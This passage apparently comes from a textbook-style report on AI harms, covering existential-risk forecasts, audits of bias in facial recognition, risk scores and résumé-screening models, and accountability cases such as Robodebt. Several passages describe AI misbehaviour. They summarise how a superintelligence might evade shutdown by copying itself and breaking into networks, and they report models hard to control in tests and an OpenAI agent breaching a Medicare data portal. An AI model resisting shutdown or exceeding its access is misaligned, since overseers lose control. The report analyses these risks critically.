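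Advocates reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities, since many of them put the risk at several percent or more. Counting only people now alive also limits the loss to 8 billion deaths, so a one-in-a-trillion risk amounts to less than a hundredth of a death on average. This answers the objection for governments, which can affect the risk substantially, but an individual's chance of affecting it is tiny. A researcher whose career lowers the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, but will almost certainly make no difference. Most voters will almost certainly not change the result of an election either, and few people conclude that voting is pointless. Still, someone who dislikes such long odds can reasonably choose to help wrongly flagged claimants instead.

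### Forecasts and reviews in late 2026

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that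 AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group's forecasts have swung before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) put measured progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace the group's scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report at less than 4 percent, and Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why the model was wrong. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

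An earlier date matters because it leaves less time to prepare, though it does not by itself make extinction more likely. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such an AI researcher reliably pursue the goals they intend. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on that problem, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

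Assessments of existing models are less alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The company had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the new rating that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

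This is evidence against the view that the models of July 2026 could have ended civilisation. It offers little reassurance about later models, because companies are working hard to remove the limits on which the judgement rests. METR assessed another danger in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

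### Is human frailty the real danger?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular arguments against giving existential risk at least as much weight as near-term concerns. One is that doing so distracts from present harms. The other two are meant to show that extinction scenarios need little separate attention.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can cause a disaster only in combination with familiar human failings, such as carelessness, selfishness and gullibility. People already have good reasons to correct those failings. If they do, they will also reduce any risk of extinction, and nobody needs to spend much on studying superintelligent machines.

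Safeguards against catastrophic misuse can fail without superintelligence. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that some dangers might arise without anyone behaving badly. Several research groups could publish results that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. A defender might call this a collective failure to coordinate. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To find out which failings matter most, people have to study the disasters. For example, the filters that Anthropic left off existed only because people had already worked out how a model might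 help someone build a weapon.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. The argument from frailty is a good reason for careful testing and firm regulation, which would also help with present harms, but it does not show that these measures would be enough.

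### Will there be time to intervene?

The checkpoints argument, which Richards and colleagues made in *Noema*, is that AI could not destroy humanity without first passing stages at which people could stop it. Swoboda and colleagues divide these stages into those before and those after a superintelligence exists.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that later interventions, such as shutting a system down, would work. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee this and could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone shut it down. This reply assumes a lot. A system may plan far better than any person and still have no way to gain control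 of a power station. Large models also need specialised hardware, which limits where copies could run. These are reasons to think that a shutdown might work, but a government would want stronger evidence before relying on one.

At the checkpoint before superintelligence, people can avoid the danger by not building it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has recommended. This works only if they recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either will happen, because new abilities have often surprised developers and no leading laboratory paused when the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023.

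Late 2026 is an early test of both conditions. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some of these models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. If so, people have recognised a danger before superintelligence arrived, as the checkpoints argument predicts. They have not agreed what to do. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, others want to stop training new models, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If that is right, the decision to release a model comes too late to be the main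 checkpoint.

### Why specialists disagree

The 111 AI experts in Field's survey also disagreed about the off switch. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93 on the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while safety researchers averaged 1.29.

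Field emphasises respondents' unfamiliarity with the arguments. Some 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with these ideas. Reading more might make them worry more, but people who find a subject unconvincing also tend not to read about it, and a correlation is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The sample is also weak, because only about 10 percent of those invited replied and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship.

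The answers may also be out of date. In the survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. By November 2026, an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

Even in 2025, though, some respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated still thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Forty-three percent held the first view and 77 percent held the second, so at least a fifth must have held both.

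## Bias: how it enters deployed systems and how it is measured

Whether to prioritize present harms or existential risk depends partly on how much harm deployed systems do and how easily people can correct it. Bias, one of these harms, can enter at any stage, from data collection to an official's use of a score, and a remedy for one stage often does nothing at another. Auditors can usually express bias as a number, although they disagree about which number to use.

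### Unrepresentative data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error. If 95 of every 100 examples come from one group, the model can reach a low total error by fitting those 95 well and the other five badly.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Two of the usual sets of test photographs were poor at revealing a racial gap because about 80 percent of the faces in one and 86 percent in the other had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. The worst product misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A buyer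 who looked only at overall accuracy, which ranged from about 88 to 94 percent, would have missed this gap. Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer its cause because they could not see the companies' training data.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent, that of Face++ from 34.5 to 4.1 percent, and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. This suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies to act, because general progress in the field should have helped Amazon too. These figures are now out of date, and they measure errors in guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying someone.

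### Labels that record past decisions

More data does not help when the labels are unfair. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents in each of two neighbourhoods use illegal drugs in a given year. Police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 30 of its drug users, against 10 in the other. A model trained to predict arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as three times as risky, although drug use is equally common in both. The developers will not find the mistake in testing, because they test the model on arrest records too. If the police then send more patrols wherever the model predicts arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the next model will learn from those arrests.

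Hiring records can have the same defect. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had used ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to build an experimental tool for rating job applicants. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers removed that penalty but could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project.

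### The wrong proxy

An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give the sickest people extra attention from nurses and doctors. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year from past insurance claims, without using race. Cost was a proxy for need, since sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care.

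Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They used diagnoses and measurements such as blood pressure to compare how ill patients with the same software score were. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but it did not predict need equally well. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and at that level Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

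That simulation used illnesses already on record, whereas a real model has to predict them. So Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. When the model predicted cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7 percent. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining health with cost reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84 percent. The original software was biased even though race was not among its inputs, and an auditor who checked only how well it predicted costs would have approved it.

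### Thresholds and the people who apply them

Even with good data and a good label, the choice of threshold affects who suffers from the mistakes. In the invented city of the first chapter, a threshold of 0.6 gave false positive rates of 5 percent for native-born claimants and 15 percent for foreign-born ones. Suppose many honest foreign-born claimants score just below 0.6 because their paperwork is complicated. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise the two rates to 7 and 25 percent, and raising it to 0.7 might reduce them to 1 and 2 percent. The higher threshold would nearly close the gap, but inspectors would miss more irregular claims.

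The people who use a system can add bias of their own. Officers in South Wales can photograph someone's face on a smartphone and search police databases for a match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's figures for 2025, and Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s account of them. Officers started 271 of these scans, and 24 percent of the people they chose were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7 percent of the area's population. Even perfect software would not change this, because officers choose whom to scan before the software runs. More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, wanted or in breach of bail, so arrests may be a fairer comparison than population. Ethnic minorities accounted for 11 percent of arrests, though arrests also depend on whom the police choose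 to stop.

People who review a system's output do not reliably correct its bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 participants screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

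### Three ways to count errors

To judge whether a system treats groups equally, an auditor has to choose which errors to count and what to divide them by. Besides the false positive rate (FPR), two measures are common. The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of people with the condition whom the system fails to flag. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

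In the invented city, the false positive rate was 7 percent. The model also missed 165 of the 500 irregular claims, a miss rate of 33 percent, and 335 of its 1,000 flags were correct, a precision of 33.5 percent. An honest claimant cares most about the false positive rate, while an inspector deciding whether a flag is worth a visit cares about precision. A dispute in 2016 showed that a system that is fair to two groups by one measure usually isn't fair by the others.

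### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who did face new charges, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

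Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of the Black defendants rated as higher risk went on to face new charges, as did 59 percent of the white defendants rated that way. On these figures, a judge had no reason to give the rating less weight for Black defendants, for whom it was slightly more often correct.

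Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and the reasoning takes only a few lines. Take a group of N people in which a share *p*, the base rate, will reoffend. The tool catches all of them except the share it misses, so it makes *p*N × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

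FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so any difference in *p* produces a difference in the false positive rate. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50 percent | Base rate 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
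| Of these, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 in 500 = 70 percent | 140 in 200 = 70 percent |
| False positive rate | 150 in 500 = 30 percent | 60 in 800 = 7.5 percent |

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged, although 70 percent of flags are correct in both groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5 percent while catching the same 350 people, the tool could make only about 37 wrong flags. Precision would then be 90 percent in that group and 70 percent in the other, and Northpointe's complaint would apply. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positives. In Broward County, about 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones faced new charges, so the conflict could not be avoided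 there.

The formula does not settle which measure a court should prefer. Some statisticians, including Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, object to comparing false positive rates at all. If every score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold, a group with more high-risk members will normally have a higher false positive rate, because a larger share of its members who do not reoffend will have had high scores. Equalising the rates would mean treating people with the same risk differently. This is a good objection if the scores measure the risk of crime. But the base rates in the dispute came from police records, and if the police charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict charges with equal precision across groups and still be an unfair predictor of crime.

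The formula is not an excuse for every gap. Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. If precision were 0.9 in both groups of the table, the false positive rates would be about 8 and 2 percent, a difference of 6 percentage points instead of more than 22. Some gaps also have nothing to do with base rates, as in the case of a British police system.

### The UK police database

Police in Britain use retrospective facial recognition to identify people after a crime. An officer uploads a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera. Software compares this image, called the probe, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody in the Police National Database and returns a list of the most similar faces. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer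 to check every possible match and to look for other evidence before acting on it.

The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory compared photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 custody pictures, divided evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the volunteer, so any face above the similarity threshold was a false match. The share of such searches that produce a false match is the false positive identification rate. In another 3,513 searches, the database held a picture of the volunteer.

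| Group | False positive identification rate, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04 percent | 91 percent |
| Asian | 4.0 percent | 98 percent |
| Black | 5.5 percent | 87 percent |

Unlike the gap in the COMPAS scores, the gap at 0.8 cannot come from different base rates, since nobody in these searches had a true match. Among Black subjects, the rate also differed greatly by sex, at 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. The gap between Asian and white faces is clearly large, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Commentators often say that the software was 100 times as likely to make a false match for an Asian face as for a white one, but the rate for white faces, 0.04 percent of fewer than 4,000 searches, represents at most one or two errors.

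At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, but the software found only 91.9 percent of the true ones, compared with 99.9 percent when it returned its best candidate without a threshold. A false match directly puts at risk someone in the database who resembles the suspect, rather than the suspect in the probe image. The person matched may never learn why the police became interested in them.

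Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, said in remarks published by DESIblitz that the council reversed it to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

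The fall from 56 to 14 percent is weaker support for the reversal than it looks, because neither figure separates true leads from false ones. Some of the lost matches must have been people who only resembled the suspect. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 rejected about 8 percent of the true matches. Real searches probably lost more, since pictures from shop cameras are worse than those used in the laboratory, and poor pictures can lower the scores of true matches too. To judge whether removing false matches justified losing true ones, the council would have needed to know how many of the missing matches were correct.

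Neither the regulator nor the public could take part in that judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that officials had not told it about the bias despite regular contact. The Home Office has declined to name the threshold now in use, but says that at the police setting the software finds the true match in more than 99 percent of searches, which implies a threshold below 0.9.

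The Home Office's main defence of police facial recognition is that officers, not software, make the decisions, so it depends on how carefully officers check the software's matches. Thames Valley Police arrested a man, Choudhury, after a facial recognition system had suggested him as a suspect. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force admitted that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology, but denied racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. If the force's account is right, the officers repeated the software's mistake. Until November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

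Replacing the software has been slow. The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm for a new national facial matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every true match and made no false ones for any group in the laboratory's tests. In February 2026, Home Office minister Hanson told Parliament in *Biometrics* (2026) that operational tests of the replacement were still to come. In March, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) to ask whether forces were still using the old algorithm outside the pilot, and whether they would have to keep the new one at the settings where it showed no bias. After the events of 2024, the second question is as important as the first, because a fair setting does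 not protect people if forces can abandon it when they want more leads.

In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*. They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that users uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published the same month, the government said it intended to introduce a law on the use of these technologies and an independent body to enforce it.

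### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applicants, and a class action against the software company Workday alleges that automated screening discriminates. Researchers look for bias with a method borrowed from labour economics, in which an experimenter sends employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether the employer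 should invite that person to a phone interview.

The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs, accepted only the Black candidate in 443, and treated the two alike in the other 22,628. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no significant difference. In a similar test of gender on thirteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

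Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This explanation fits OpenAI's models, but only one model in the audit dates from before 2024, and the audit did not test the cause. Applicants with white names have as much reason to object to a gap that disadvantages them as applicants with Black names did in 2023.

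*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) complicates the result with a test of salary estimates. The study used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

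However, besides different names and pronouns, the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the two influences separately in a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models. When the descriptions were the same, a male name and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised it in every case.

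GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, favoured women when choosing whom to interview but gave the male versions higher salaries. The pay gap seems to have come from the descriptions, since Keita and colleagues found no significant effect of the name and pronouns alone. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether a word like "decisive" is relevant to the work. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found the same split in most of the older models tested with only a changed name or pronoun, which were more willing to hire women but offered them lower pay. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias by name in four models, using 210 résumés. A company that wants to know whether its tool is fair therefore has to test that tool on the decision it will make.

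### What has been fixed

Developers have made the most progress on bias in software that recognises some faces less well than others. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that, in American government tests, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 percent for a 2018 version to 0.5 percent for one submitted in 2024. The British police database kept using a version released in 2020. Much of the remaining problem there could be solved by buying and installing newer software and holding the police to a fair setting.

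Bad labels are harder to fix, because a newer model trained on the same labels will repeat the mistake. Someone has to notice that the label measures the wrong thing and then find a record of something better. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because hospitals record illnesses as well as bills. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that led to no arrest. When base rates differ between groups, only near-perfect prediction would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, so a legislature or a court has to decide which errors matter more.

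A correction can also fail when the system is used on new people. Amsterdam's developers found that an early version of their welfare model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, and they removed most of the difference by giving some training examples more weight than others. In the live pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

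## Accountability: who answers when a system does harm

Accountability concerns the institutions around an AI system, unlike bias, security and safety, which concern how the system behaves. In 2024, British police chiefs went back to a biased facial recognition setting and did not have to defend the decision to the data protection regulator, because nobody had told the regulator about the bias.

Institutions that hold AI deployers accountable determine whether anyone puts right the harms from bias, security failures and safety failures. A wrongly flagged claimant recovers her payments only if some office must hear her complaint and can reverse the decision. An agency that must pay for its mistakes also has a reason to look for them. None of this can start while the harm is secret. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did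 not hear of it until September.

### How responsibility gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. She and colleagues including Cooper and Laufer applied them to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

The problem of many hands has grown because developers now reuse whole models as well as code. Suppose a small firm adapts a large company's language model to summarise welfare claimants' letters, and the summaries leave out important facts. The large company may have failed to say what its model was unsuitable for, or the small firm may have ignored the warning. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through such a chain is difficult but technically possible.

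Programmers have long treated bugs as a natural hazard that nobody is to blame for. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, where everyone expects some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that was 94 percent accurate in testing. When it misses a patient's tumour, the developers can reply that they expected 6 mistakes in 100. If its accuracy later falls well below 94 percent, they may call that a bug too, though the cause might be their carelessness. A hospital can use the expected error rate to estimate how many mistakes to prepare for, but the rate doesn't determine who should compensate the patients.

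Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet causes the death, but it has no intentions and cannot be held responsible. The last barrier to accountability is that software companies claim the rights of owners while disclaiming, in their terms of service, responsibility for what the software does.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies build and sell software and the way institutions adopt it, not to software itself. Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the problem is more fundamental. He starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions divide control between maker and user. The user is responsible if a normally burning candle sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the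 candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

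The argument applies best to systems that learn while in use. The invented city's welfare model doesn't learn in use, because its internal numbers stop changing when training ends. Its developers still can't predict every score, but they and the city control whether to use it, what to use it for and how claimants can appeal. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. The law also often holds someone liable for harm they didn't control, for instance when an employer has to pay for an employee's careless driving.

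Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That may be the better description, but it is little comfort to a victim, because when many parties are responsible, each can blame the others.

The blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument they relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble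 with a clogged pipe. Early headlines still blamed human error.

Elish saw the same danger in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The car's software had also failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian.

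Elish's argument is a warning about rules that require a human to approve each decision. If an inspector must approve a welfare model's flags without knowing the reasons for them, the rule gives the inspector responsibility but very little control.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-documented failures of accountability in automated government, involved no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who described the scheme as "not technically an AI system" but thought its lessons relevant to the regulation of AI.

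Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government averaged people's incomes from tax records over the fortnights in a period and compared the result with the fortnightly incomes they had reported when claiming benefits. For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the computer calculates A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the person would appear to have been overpaid A$200 each time, or A$2,600 in total, when they actually owe nothing.

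Income averaging works only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, adds that it was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

The scheme also made recipients disprove the debt. If they did not send enough information to explain the discrepancy, the government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so people might need payslips from employers they had left years before.

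The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation.

The mistake could be found without any technical inspection of the system. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person had earned in each fortnight. A minute sent to two ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal that said no new legislation was needed and avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. After the launch, a tribunal rejected the method in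 numerous individual cases, but the government kept applying it to everyone else.

Matthias's theory therefore does not easily explain Robodebt. The scheme worked exactly as its designers had specified, yet for years no one was held responsible. Opaque models may make it harder to assign responsibility, but institutions can create the same problem with simple arithmetic.

### Who answered for it

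The answer to who was responsible for Robodebt changed as more documents came out. In June 2021, a judge approved a first settlement of a class action by the scheme's victims. The summary in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) calls the scheme a "shameful chapter". The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

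A Royal Commission, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then sat from August 2022 to July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the victims would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful and would cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both possibilities. The class action had settled for A$112 million before anyone could make this argument properly. The private lawsuit had not brought out the documents a court would have needed to judge the claim.

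The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them, both former officials, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, a former minister for social services who later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

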